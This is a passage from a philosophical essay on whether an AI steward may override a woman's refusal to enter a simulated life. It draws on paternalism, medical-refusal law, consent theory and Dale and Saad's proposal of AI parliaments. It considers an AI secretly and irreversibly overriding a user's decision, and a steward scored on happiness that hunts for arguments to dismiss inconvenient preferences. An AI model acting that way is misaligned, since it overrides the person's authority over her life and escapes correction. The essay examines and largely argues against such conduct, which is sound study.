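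### Whether anyone could know both lives

Another difficulty is that a fully informed Ana may be impossible. David Sobel raised this objection to full-information accounts in 1994, and Rosati raised a version of it the following year. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example of first kisses. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, a person would need to know what each would be like. But after a few of them, she could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone.

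*Against utilitarianism*, the writer gwern's online outline of Sobel's 1994 paper, describes two ways of informing the adviser. She could live the possible lives one after another and remember them all, but then what she already knows would change how each new life feels. Or she could forget each life before beginning the next, in which case her judgments at different times may conflict and someone would need a method for combining them.

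This problem is especially acute in Ana's choice. Part of the experience of the simulated life is believing that it is real, and Ana+ cannot share that belief while she gives her advice because she knows the life is simulated. She could forget the truth, live in the machine for a while and then come back with her memories. But she would then remember a happy life that she knows was an illusion. Someone could call her disappointment an accurate response to the facts, or a distortion that Ana would never suffer inside the machine.

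Rosati also doubts that the fully informed self would have any authority over the actual one. As Norlin (1995) summarizes her argument, a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A woman who had lived thousands of lives might care about very different things from Ana, and Ana could reasonably ask why that woman's wishes should govern her. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also objects that these accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that ideals can be among a person's motivations. Ana's ideals could then help shape Ana+'s advice, as they do in Yudkowsky's proposal.

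Defenders of idealization can also settle for less than perfect information. The gwern outline points out that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, which no method of judging lives could provide. To advise Ana, the steward needs a reasonable comparison of two lives, not a ranking of every life she could have. It could offer her a week in the machine, with her memories restored afterward. She would learn how it felt, which no survey respondent knows, but she would learn less about what spending forty years there would be like.

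### What justifies idealizing

Even if a fully informed Ana is possible, it isn't obvious why her desires should count for more than the actual Ana's. David Enoch pressed this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005), and Sobel describes Enoch's analogy with a watch. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the correct time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a slow watch would be right by definition and would need no repair. Improving Ana's desires likewise makes sense if they are evidence of some independent truth about her good. But many people who idealize preferences think that desires *make* things good for a person, and on that view it is unclear why her desires would need improving.

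Idealized desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Sobel mentions a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not be good for her. Enoch accepts that idealizing helps with such cases but considers this a poor reason to adopt it, since anyone can adjust a theory until it gives the answers they already believe. He makes an exception for theories that openly aim to revise how people think about value.

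Sobel replies that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. The woman wants a happy marriage to her sweetheart, and no such marriage is available. He compares idealizing to a careful test of someone's favorite ice cream, in which the experimenters clear her palate between flavors and vary the order. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavor, and the experimenters can choose the precautions without knowing which flavor she will prefer. Enoch was not persuaded by this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

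Sobel's defense justifies giving Ana an accurate picture of both lives, but not removing her attachment to the life she has, unless that attachment depends on a false picture of one of them. Sobel says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it does not provide an accurate forecast. So the version of idealization with the clearest justification may leave Ana's refusal in place.

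### Informed preferences as a target for AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behavior reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests or wellbeing, and moral values. Ana's instruction and intention are to stay. Her informed preferences depend on how her rational and informed self is defined, and her wellbeing depends on which theory of wellbeing is true.

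Gabriel thinks that informed preferences would avoid many errors caused by missing information and poor reasoning. But an AI system can't observe these preferences directly, so it has to infer them by correcting what people actually want. Informed preferences can also be harmful, since a rational and informed person might still want to hurt herself or others. Some philosophers respond that rationality also rules out worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but Gabriel considers this view too contested to rely on. A steward that declared Ana's attachment irrational in this stronger sense would face the same dispute.

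He prefers to align AI with principles, which can combine a person's own direction, limits based on her interests, and considerations such as rights. He stresses that even if something is in a person's interest, that does not settle what anyone may do. On this approach, the steward could refuse to help Ana harm herself and still not be permitted to force a benefit on her.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call informed preferences a partial solution. They work well when a person's preferences change because she learns something. If Ana would stop refusing once she learned that she had misread the offer, the steward has good reason to tell her. But people's values also drift, adapt to their surroundings, or change because they decide to live differently, and then the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones.

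Life in the machine could easily change Ana in this way. After ten years she might love it because she had discovered how good it was, or because people adapt to wherever they are. A steward that counted her later approval as an informed preference could justify almost any move that she would eventually get used to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is hard to say which changes of value are legitimate. They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow standards for a good assistant that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. The question then becomes what a good assistant does when an informed person says no.

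### Telling Ana and asking again

The steward could avoid many of these problems by helping Ana to reflect instead of simulating her reflection. It could first ask her whether she would enter the machine, whether she would leave it if she were already inside, and which life she would pick if neither were hers yet. Then it could show her the answers together and, if they differed, explain that status quo bias is one possible reason and a sensible attachment to her own life is another. It should also tell her how weak the evidence about bias is. She could change any of her answers or keep them all, and the steward could ask again after a few months.

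Economists have tried similar procedures with much smaller decisions. In an experiment published in 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider when their choices broke a rule they had selected. Many revised their choices to fit the rule. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked students at Cornell University about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered answers were more consistent with most of the standard rules.

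These results suggest that people regard some of their own inconsistencies as mistakes, which an observer could not establish from their original choices alone. Some participants may have changed their answers because they felt the experimenters expected it. Even so, the procedure has an advantage over an idealization that the steward designs, because the person herself says whether a rule matters to her.

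Ana could consider the rule that her choice should not depend on which life she already has. If she rejects it, wanting to keep her life in both scenarios is not a mistake by her own standards. If she accepts it, she has a reason to change one of her answers, though she still has to decide which.

The lottery experiments are also a weak guide to how well people would reflect on a simulated life. Participants knew what money was worth to them, and they could check a conflict between two gambles with a little arithmetic. Nobody has lived in an experience machine, so Ana would be comparing a familiar life with one she can only imagine. Reflection might not remove the bias, because she would still be deciding from inside her present life. She might also accept Samuelson and Zeckhauser's explanation of status quo bias but doubt that it applied to her, as some students did.

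A second refusal would nonetheless be better evidence than the first if reflection helps at all. Take the earlier invented example, in which 60 percent of people refuse out of bias and the other 40 percent judge the offer on its merits, getting it right three times out of four. Now suppose that the procedure frees half of the biased group, so that 70 percent judge on the merits:

chance of a second refusal if the simulated life is worse = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.825

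chance of a second refusal if the simulated life is better = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.475

If the odds start even, the chance that the simulated life is worse rises to 0.825 ÷ (0.825 + 0.475), or about 63 percent, compared with 56 percent after the first refusal. If the procedure frees nobody, the figure stays at 56 percent.

All of this depends on the steward informing Ana fairly, and a system aiming for a particular answer may be able to talk her into it. Yudkowsky, who has a different worry, thinks a system acting on humanity's extrapolated volition should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they need to work out their own philosophies. The steward should therefore be brief and leave Ana time to think by herself, but this is a poor reason to keep her uninformed about a decision that would end her present life.

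Asking Ana also tests the steward's model of her. Suppose it predicts that she will accept once she understands the evidence about bias, but she studies the evidence, shows that she understands it, and still refuses. That failure gives the steward less reason to trust predictions about her that it can't check, such as that she would agree if she reflected more or were better informed. Whether even an accurate prediction of her agreement could replace her consent is a separate question.

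## Treating the refusal as a decision that belongs to the person

Suppose the steward correctly predicts that Ana would accept its offer after a year of careful reflection, but she hasn't done that reflection and refuses today. On one view, her refusal settles the matter, whatever caused it and however good the simulated life would be. The classic statement of this view is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In a passage that Dworkin examines in *Paternalism*, Mill denies that anyone may compel a person to do something just "because it will make him happier". He allows force to prevent harm to others, but never for the person's own good.

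Mill's principle applies even if Ana is wrong about her own good. Likewise, people are entitled to waste their own money, though others may tell them they are wasting it.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill did allow people to interfere in some cases. In his example, a man is about to cross a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. The officer may seize him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the man hears the warning and still wants to cross, the officer must let him.

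The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into a distinction between two kinds of paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not voluntary enough to count as their own. Hard paternalism protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism. His critic Arneson quotes his reason in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*: a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". Feinberg called the resulting right personal sovereignty.

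In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg calls a choice fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and nobody and nothing compels her. Misinformation, alcohol, strong excitement and poor reasoning make a choice less voluntary. At the other extreme, someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt has not chosen to eat arsenic. Most choices fall in between.

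Feinberg tests this standard on a man who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If the man wrongly thinks the drug is safe, the state may stop him, because he is not choosing the harm. If he wants to be harmed, his request is so odd that the state may stop him until he convinces a panel that he is thinking clearly. Feinberg has the most trouble with the case where the man knows the risks and says the pleasure is worth them. The man may be a convinced hedonist, and Feinberg thinks a state that could declare his philosophy unsound would inevitably misuse that power.

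Ana would give up pleasure to keep her life, whereas the hedonist would give up part of his life for pleasure. If the state may not overrule his hedonism, it is hard to see why a steward could overrule her rejection of hedonism.

### Whether status quo bias makes a refusal involuntary

The steward could accept all this and still argue that Ana's refusal is not voluntary. Arneson lists cognitive error among the things that make a choice less voluntary on Feinberg's account. *A Restriction Maybe, but is it Paternalism?* goes further and argues that biases routinely prevent people from exercising their autonomy, and that government action to correct them is often not paternalistic.

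Status quo bias affects many ordinary choices. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found signs of it in decisions about investments and health plans, and it probably helps keep many people in their jobs and homes. If the bias were enough to make a choice involuntary, other people could take over a large part of almost everyone's life. Feinberg could avoid this result by saying that the bias makes a choice somewhat less voluntary without making it involuntary.

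As Arneson explains, Feinberg requires a choice to be "voluntary enough", and the standard rises with the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of reversing it. Ana's refusal leaves her in a reasonably good life, and she can change her mind next year, but she could never undo an acceptance. The standard should therefore be fairly low for a refusal and very high for an acceptance, so the steward has more reason to question her thinking if she says yes.

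A hedonist would object that a refusal could deprive Ana of decades of great happiness. The strength of this objection depends partly on whether missing a benefit counts as a harm. Feinberg treats guiding people toward their own good, whether they like it or not, as an extreme version of paternalism that goes beyond protecting them from harming themselves. Even if the lost happiness is a harm, it builds up gradually, and Ana can stop it at any time by accepting.

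Feinberg also allows officials to presume that a choice is not voluntary if it is plainly self-damaging and most calm, normal people would not make it. His example is a man about to chop off his own hand. A policeman may stop him by force, and a tribunal can then find out whether he is competent and really wants to do it. Ana's refusal does not justify this presumption, since most people refuse Nozick's offer too.

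Suppose her refusal did turn out to be largely involuntary. Feinberg thinks even such a choice deserves protection unless there is good reason to think it dangerous. A drunk man's decision to walk home may not be very voluntary, but if the road is safe, nobody should stop him. Soft paternalism would let the steward make sure that Ana understands the offer and isn't deciding in a panic. If she still refuses after that, only hard paternalism could justify moving her.

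### Medical refusal as a precedent

Doctors have long faced a similar problem, often with a life at stake. In July 1992, a woman of about 20, known in court as Miss T, was in an English hospital with pneumonia after a road accident. She was 34 weeks pregnant. Her mother was a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions, and Miss T described herself as a former Witness who kept some of the beliefs. After spending time alone with her mother, she told a nurse, unprompted, that she did not want a transfusion. She repeated this that night before a Caesarean section and signed a form that nobody had explained to her. When she asked whether there were alternatives to blood, a doctor reassured her that there were, though he said they carried oxygen less well. The baby was stillborn. Miss T's condition worsened until she was sedated and on a ventilator, and her father and boyfriend asked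 a court to allow a transfusion.

In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the transfusion was lawful. But the leading judge, Lord Donaldson, said that an adult with mental capacity has an absolute right to refuse treatment, whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". The only possible exception he mentioned was a refusal that might kill a viable fetus.

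These conclusions are compatible because the judges doubted that Miss T had really refused blood in the situation that arose. The trial judge found that she had not meant to refuse it if she would die without it, and that nobody had explained the danger. Lord Donaldson thought there was also enough evidence to find that she had been too ill and drugged to decide, or that her mother's influence had overcome her own will. In general, he said, a refusal does not bind doctors if the patient lacked capacity, expressed someone else's will rather than her own, relied on a false assumption, or did not intend the refusal to cover what later happened.

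Some of these exceptions could apply to Ana. If she refuses because the steward has misdescribed the machine, she is relying on a false assumption. If she says she won't go while her sister is ill, her refusal may not apply after her sister recovers. But Ana is awake, so the steward can correct the mistake or ask her again.

The Court of Appeal also distinguished persuading a patient from deciding for her. Doctors may try to change the mind of a patient who can still decide. If she no longer can, they may consider whether she meant her refusal to apply in the new circumstances. But they may not set it aside on the grounds that she would have reversed it. Lord Donaldson said that doing so would "simply [...] deny his right of decision". A steward that moved Ana because she would agree after a year's reflection would do much the same, with less justification, because it could still ask her.

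Lord Donaldson said that doctors should resolve doubts about a refusal in favor of preserving life. This doesn't help the steward, because Ana's life is not in danger. In her case, doubt is a reason to avoid the irreversible step.

### Whether Ana has capacity

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* now sets the general rules on capacity. A person is presumed to have capacity unless it is established that she lacks it. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to, and they may not treat her as unable merely because her decision is unwise.

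Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do one or more of the following:

- understand the relevant information, including the likely consequences of each choice
- remember it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision

The inability must also result from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works. This can be temporary.

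Ana can explain the offer, remember it and say no, so the steward could only dispute her ability to weigh the information. If the thought of leaving home terrified her so much that she could not consider the offer, the steward might have a case. But someone can weigh two lives and still give too much weight to the familiar one. Status quo bias is also common in healthy people. If it counted as an impairment, most adults would lack capacity for many of their decisions, which is the same problem that Feinberg's standard has.

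Proving that Ana is biased would therefore not be enough. Take the earlier invented example, in which 60 percent of people refuse out of bias and the rest judge the offer on its merits. If the odds of either life being better start even, 80 percent of people refuse altogether, so:

share of refusals that come from bias = 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 75 percent

The Act requires capacity to be decided on the balance of probabilities, meaning that incapacity has to be more likely than not. With these figures the steward could show that Ana's refusal probably comes from bias, but that would be no evidence about whether she can understand and weigh the offer.

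Even if she did lack capacity, the steward could not act on its forecast alone. Anyone acting for her under the Act must serve her best interests. To work out what these are, they must consider her past and present wishes, her values, and whether she is likely to regain capacity. They must also consider whether a less restrictive option would work equally well. They may restrain her only to prevent harm, and only in proportion to how likely and serious the harm is.

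English law could be mistaken about what people are morally entitled to. But it upholds this right even when a patient refuses treatment for no reason and dies within hours. Anyone who thinks the law is right about that patient needs a special reason to treat Ana differently, and the only reason the steward can offer is that she would be happier.

### Why reflective consent is not enough

The steward might say that it does respect Ana's autonomy, because it gives her what she would choose on reflection. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that this reasoning conflates two things people want from autonomy.

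Enoch compares two conscious patients who refuse a lifesaving blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to who she is. The other is afraid of needles and may wish he could get rid of the fear. Enoch thinks it would be worse to force the transfusion on the Christian Scientist, because that would attack something she identifies with. He calls the value at stake non-alienation, which means a person's life should fit her own deep commitments.

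Enoch calls the other value sovereignty, meaning having the final say over certain matters. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, and may well be better off without it. But if he insists, the decision is his, and she fails to respect his autonomy by withholding the salt.

The consent a person would give under better conditions can sometimes serve non-alienation, because it can show that a treatment fits her deeper commitments. It cannot serve sovereignty, because if the decision is hers and she has actually said no, it doesn't matter that she would have said yes in other circumstances. Enoch compares hypothetical consent in such cases to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person.

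Ana's attachment to her life could resemble either patient's refusal. If she is proud of it, moving her would violate both values. But she may see it as a fear that has always held her back, and then moving would fit her deeper commitments. The steward could then claim to serve non-alienation by moving her, but it would still be making a decision that belonged to her.

Enoch does not say that sovereignty always takes priority. He is unsure whether doctors may force a transfusion on the conscious patient who fears needles, but he thinks they may give it if that patient falls unconscious. This does not clearly allow the steward to put Ana in the machine while she sleeps. Being unconscious removes most of the problem for the patient, who objects to the needle, but Ana objects to living in the machine, where she would wake up. The patient also needs blood to survive, whereas the steward can wait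 until morning and ask Ana.

Enoch makes a similar point about politics. A dictator who ruled in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator if nobody else had any say. A steward with an excellent model of Ana would be much like that dictator if it never let her answer count.

### The case for overriding her

The American philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people should sometimes lose the freedom to make bad choices. Psychologists have shown that people often reason badly about how to get what they want, and education does not reliably fix this. If someone wants a long, healthy life but smokes because she underestimates the danger, Conly thinks a ban on cigarettes helps her live by her own values. The ban need not insult her, since it reflects the abilities that people really have.

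Conly accepts such laws only if they prevent something that really conflicts with people's long-term ends, they work, their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and they are the most efficient way to get the result. These conditions answer many of the usual worries about meddling officials. They also expose a weakness in the view that a refusal always binds, since that view can leave people to suffer from mistakes they would hate to have made.

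The steward would struggle to meet the first condition. Most smokers want to stay healthy, so smoking fairly clearly defeats one of their own aims. It is much less clear that refusing the machine defeats any of Ana's aims, because she may want to live in the real world more than she wants to be happy. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes correcting a person by standards within her own outlook, including those of her ideal self, from correcting her by an outside standard. Conly relies on the person's own standards. A steward that moved Ana on the grounds that only happiness matters would be using an outside standard, unless Ana agreed.

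Arneson goes further and lets a person's good outweigh her own view of it. He argues that no right is absolute, because an infringement of any right can be trivial while the stakes are enormous. A seat belt law hardly limits drivers' control over their lives, and he regards rejecting such laws on principle as fanaticism. He also doubts that voluntariness matters as much as Feinberg thinks, since people can make a series of fully voluntary choices that each end in disaster, and others can live very well without deliberating much.

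Arneson's argument seriously challenges the claim that a refusal binds no matter what. If Ana were in constant agony and a brief, harmless intervention against her will would cure her, many people would find it hard to insist on her sovereignty. But the argument is most convincing when the gain is huge and the interference slight. Here, the steward would take away almost every later decision about Ana's real life, including whether to return to it. Her current life is also reasonably good, and it is uncertain whether the simulated one would be better for her.

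The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope also defends hard paternalism, but only under strict conditions. These include strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent, and no morally preferable alternative that restricts autonomy less. The steward has weak evidence of bias, would provide a benefit more than prevent a harm, and could keep improving Ana's ordinary life instead.

A forecast that counts only happiness may also leave out part of what is good for Ana. Enoch holds that autonomy makes a life better, other things being equal, and Arneson agrees that it is a key part of a good life. Hedonists would say that control over their lives benefits people only when it makes them happier. They could still have practical reasons to honor refusals, such as the risk of bad forecasts and the fear people would feel if their stewards might move them at night. Arneson reads Mill's case against paternalism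 in this way, as a strategy for making people's lives go well. These reasons would weaken as forecasts improved, so someone who thinks the decision is simply Ana's will not want to rely on them alone.

### Pension defaults and permanent changes

There are also gentler ways to act on evidence of bias. Sunstein and Thaler argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003) that institutions can influence what people do while leaving them free to choose. People often have unclear preferences, and starting points and default rules inevitably affect their choices. An employer, for example, has to decide what happens to workers who never fill in the pension form. They later described the aim of such policies, which they call nudges, as making people better off "as judged by themselves".

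Automatic enrollment fits this description fairly well. An employee can see the contributions on her payslip, ask a friend whether they are a good idea, and leave the plan. If she stays, it may be partly from inertia, so staying does not prove that she approves, but she still has the information and the power to object.

A permanent simulation differs in all these respects, while a short trial that Ana agrees to is much closer to the pension:

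| | Does she know? | Can she get out? | If she was not biased after all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pension enrollment | Yes | Yes | She opts out after losing some take-home pay |
| A week in the machine, with her consent | Before and after | It ends by itself | She has lost a week |
| A permanent simulation she forgets entering | No | No | She never finds out |

The last column matters because the steward may have misdiagnosed Ana. The policy researcher Sherzod Abdukadirov points out that if officials see a bias where none exists, a paternalistic nudge pushes people toward a worse choice, but people can ignore a nudge that doesn't steer them. A reminder that status quo bias exists would do Ana little harm if she didn't have the bias.

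Ana also could not judge the permanent simulation for herself afterward, because she would believe it was real. To meet Sunstein and Thaler's standard, she would have to know what had happened.

If the steward put Ana in the machine by default, telling her the truth and showing her the exit would be far better than hiding the truth. But a default is meant for people who have not decided, and Ana has already refused, which is equivalent to opting out of the pension. If she stayed, that would not prove the steward right, because any status quo bias would now favor the machine.

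### When there is no clear refusal

A rule of honoring refusals gives no guidance when nobody has refused. Suppose the steward discovers Daniel, who has lived in a machine for years without knowing it. To ask whether he wants to leave, the steward would have to tell him where he is, and he may wish he had never found out.

If Daniel chose the machine knowing that he would forget, he has already made a decision about this situation. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson describes it, people have authority over their own futures, so they can bind their later selves. Waking Daniel against his instructions would then also override his decision. But his instructions, like a patient's refusal, may not cover everything. He probably did not mean to stay if the simulated life became miserable. It is also unclear how much of their future people can sign away. Feinberg notes that courts will not enforce a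 contract to sell oneself into slavery, and entering a machine for life with no way to reconsider is similar in some ways.

If someone put Daniel there without asking, there is no earlier choice to respect. Telling him, as gently as possible, would at least give him the decision he never had. If he then says he wants to stay, the steward should not force him out just so that he lives in reality. His answer may come from status quo bias, but so may Ana's, and anyone who respects her refusal has to respect his too. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) starts from the thought that consent is extremely important but often suspicious, and discusses preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances. That suspicion is a reason to check that Daniel understands his options before accepting his answer.

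A child's refusal is not always binding. In *In re J (a minor)* (1992), a court could overrule a girl's clearly expressed wishes about medical treatment. Parents' authority is also limited. When Miss T was small, a court gave her mother custody but forbade her to bring the girl up as a Jehovah's Witness, so that Miss T could decide about the faith for herself when she was old enough. The same reasoning counts against putting a child in a permanent simulation, since she would never get to make the decision, but it doesn't count against an hour of virtual reality after school.

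People who do not exist yet cannot refuse a life or be attached to one. If a community planned to raise its next generation in simulations, nobody could object that this overrode the children's wishes, and the planners would have to rely on some view about what makes a life good. The children's later approval would not settle whether the planners had chosen well, because people tend to grow attached to whichever life they get. The planners could still make sure that the children eventually learned the truth and were able to leave.

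Sometimes a default has to apply to someone who cannot answer. Suppose doctors can give an unconscious man a pleasant simulated life until he recovers, if he ever does. He has made no decision for them to override, so the consent he would probably have given carries weight, as Enoch thinks it does for an unconscious patient who needs blood. The doctors should look for anything he has said about simulations and ask the people who know him what he valued. If they find nothing and go ahead, they should choose a simulation they can stop. Once he can understand the question, they should tell him he has been in a simulation and ask what he wants.

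## AI systems that debunk human preferences themselves

So far, people have supplied the steward's argument about status quo bias. A capable AI system could also devise its own debunking arguments against any preference it encounters, and act on them. An unsound argument could then do great harm, because Ana's fate would depend on whether the system accepted it. Dale and Saad (2024) examine this danger in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, and say that earlier work on aligning AI with human values had not discussed it.

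Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking, which targets values that natural selection shaped. The logic matches that of the Waterloo pill, so much of what they say carries over to status quo bias. In both cases an AI has to decide how far a fact about where a value came from should change what it promotes. But status quo bias affects particular choices, while evolutionary arguments can threaten all of morality at once. Researchers can also test for status quo bias by changing which option people already have, whereas nobody can rerun evolution. Status quo bias may also leave room for correction, which Dale and Saad treat as an important difference between debunking arguments. Even if Ana's refusal is a mistake, the steward can still consult the other things she cares about.

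### Three kinds of target

Dale and Saad distinguish three kinds of target for an AI, and debunking arguments affect all three. Psychological targets are facts about minds, such as what people prefer or would prefer with full information. Procedural targets are the results of a procedure, such as a referendum. Normative targets use ideas of what is good or right, either directly ("benefit humans") or indirectly ("promote whatever the true moral theory endorses"). A target can belong to more than one kind.

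If the target is normative, a debunking argument can remove a value from it or reduce the value's weight. It can also make the builders less confident in their own moral views and so lead them to include values they had dismissed.

A debunking argument can matter even if the AI has a psychological target. Ana wants to stay, whatever caused that preference, but people may also want their preferences to respond to evidence about where they came from. If Ana would like to be rid of any preference that stems from a bias, a steward that serves her preferences should look into her refusal. The steward can't use the debunking argument on her behalf if she doesn't care where the refusal came from.

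For a procedural target, debunking can affect whose preferences count, which of their preferences count, whether the procedure is fair, and what limits its results must respect. Dale and Saad imagine that people exclude digital minds from a vote because of an evolved bias. Debunking that bias would be a reason to include these minds. But debunking could also be used to exclude people. If a community voted on whether to raise its children in simulations, someone could propose dismissing every vote against the plan as status quo bias.

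Dale and Saad also think the right target may depend on a system's power. There may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only her, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. Ana's steward is close to the personal assistant, except that it also affects her sister.

### Why an AI should err toward changing too little

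Dale and Saad call it naive for builders to try to keep debunking arguments away from an AI, because the premises are scattered across its training data and a capable system could work out the arguments itself. It might even notice that the arguments were missing and infer that someone was hiding a good reason for it to change its values.

Training an AI to accept every debunking argument would quickly give it values that nobody intended. Training it to accept only the good ones is better, but it may generalize wrongly from the examples. An AI that learns to reject prejudice against animals because it comes from human tribalism might also reject the importance of friends and family, which could have a similar origin.

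Since no training method is reliable here, Dale and Saad ask whether it is worse for an AI to change its values too much or too little. They argue that an incorrect response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct response would not make a dangerous AI safe. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from most mistakes but not from adopting a goal that destroys her future. They conclude that AI systems should err toward changing their values too little, as long as people can correct them later.

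This argument is about an AI's own values and catastrophes for humanity, so applying it to Ana extends it. But a steward meant to serve her preferences changes its own target when it decides that one of them doesn't count. And although a mistake about Ana would ruin only one life, a steward with millions of users could repeat it for all of them.

A simple calculation shows how permanence matters. Suppose Ana has 40 years left, and the simulated life would be either 3 points a year better for her or 2 points a year worse. Suppose also that the steward would find out which if it waited a year. Waiting costs her 3 points if the machine is better. Moving her now costs her 2 × 40 = 80 points if it is worse. If *q* is the chance that the machine is better, moving her now has the higher expected value only when:

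3*q* > 80 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* > 80 ÷ 83, or about 96 percent

Now suppose Ana is in constant pain, so she loses 60 points for each year outside the machine if the machine is better. The threshold falls to 80 ÷ 140, or about 57 percent. The asymmetry is much weaker when delay prolongs suffering, unless something less drastic, such as better pain relief, would make the wait bearable. It also weakens if the steward would learn nothing by waiting. Both thresholds are based only on her wellbeing and leave out her right to decide.

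The case for erring toward too little change depends on whether a mistake can be undone, not on which life is familiar, so the rule is not just status quo bias built into a machine, as someone could object. If Ana could leave the simulation whenever she liked and always knew where she was, a mistaken move would do her very little harm and the case for waiting would mostly disappear, even though a bias toward her present life could be just as strong as before.

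### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad set out four requirements for any method of handling debunking arguments:

- Sensitivity: it works on highly capable AIs that know about these arguments and respond to them.
- Conservatism: if the AIs err, they err toward changing too little.
- Corrigibility: overseers can correct the AIs' mistaken responses.
- Competitiveness: it doesn't cost so much that developers choose unsafe systems instead.

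Moving Ana permanently would violate corrigibility, since she would never know that there was a mistake to report.

To meet the four requirements, they propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when a large share of its members agree. They hope that different arguments would mislead different members, so that a bad argument would usually lead to inaction, which people can correct. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges acts by moral rules) and a defender of common-sense morality. Testers show them made-up evidence that evolution explains the human belief that early death is bad. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary, and one vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

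Such a parliament would keep Ana fairly safe if moving her required everyone's agreement and the members really disagreed, but the evidence that they would disagree is mixed. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 50 medical dilemmas in which values such as respecting a patient's wishes and acting in her best interest conflict. The models differed substantially in which values they favored, but each gave nearly the same answers every time, even where doctors were sharply divided. A parliament of different models would therefore contain some real disagreement about values, but copies of one model would add very little.

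Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

To see what this could do to a parliament, suppose that a bad argument has a 20 percent chance of persuading each of three members. If their errors are independent, it persuades all three 0.8 percent of the time. Now suppose that in a share *c* of cases the members all respond alike, and otherwise they respond independently. The correlation between any two members is then *c*, and:

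chance that all three are wrong = *c* × 0.20 + (1 − *c*) × 0.008

With a correlation of 0.77, this is about 16 percent, so the other two members add very little protection. With a correlation of 0.2, it is under 5 percent. Forecasting errors may not be a good guide to philosophical errors. Still, anyone who builds a parliament should measure the correlation before relying on the vote.

Assigning different roles to copies of one model may not solve the problem. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) finds that simulated characters rarely change their values during conversations, but that models struggle to portray people with moderate values. The copy assigned to represent common-sense morality might therefore represent it poorly from the start.

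Dale and Saad leave open whether members should debate before voting. Debate might help people understand the decision, but it could also lead to groupthink or let one member dominate. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most about 3 percent of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent. When the models took turns, the order affected the result. This favors independent votes, since the outcome of a debate about Ana could depend on which member spoke first or was least likely to change its verdict.

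Dale and Saad accept that a parliament is much less appealing where inaction is dangerous, as in combat or highway driving. The same would be true if Ana were in agony. They also acknowledge that several AIs cost more to run than one, though they don't consider this a serious obstacle. They say only experiments can show whether the approach works for other kinds of argument. Arguments that appeal to status quo bias would be a natural kind to test.

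### Debunking only the inconvenient preferences

Suppose the steward's builders score it on how much happier Ana becomes. Her refusal lowers the score, and a debunking argument that let the steward ignore her refusal would raise it. The steward therefore has an incentive to look for such arguments against any preference that lowers its score.

The steward would easily find debunking arguments, because almost any preference has a causal explanation. It could attribute Ana's love of her sister to kin selection, her novel to a desire for status, and her wish to live among real people to habit. It could also debunk her desire for happiness, which evolution explains at least as well, but it would have no incentive to look for that argument. Each argument might seem reasonable on its own, but the steward would be biased in which ones it looked for.

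A search like this can succeed even against a perfectly sound preference. Suppose that any single argument against it has a 20 percent chance of looking convincing by luck. If the steward tries ten independent arguments, the chance that at least one looks convincing is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

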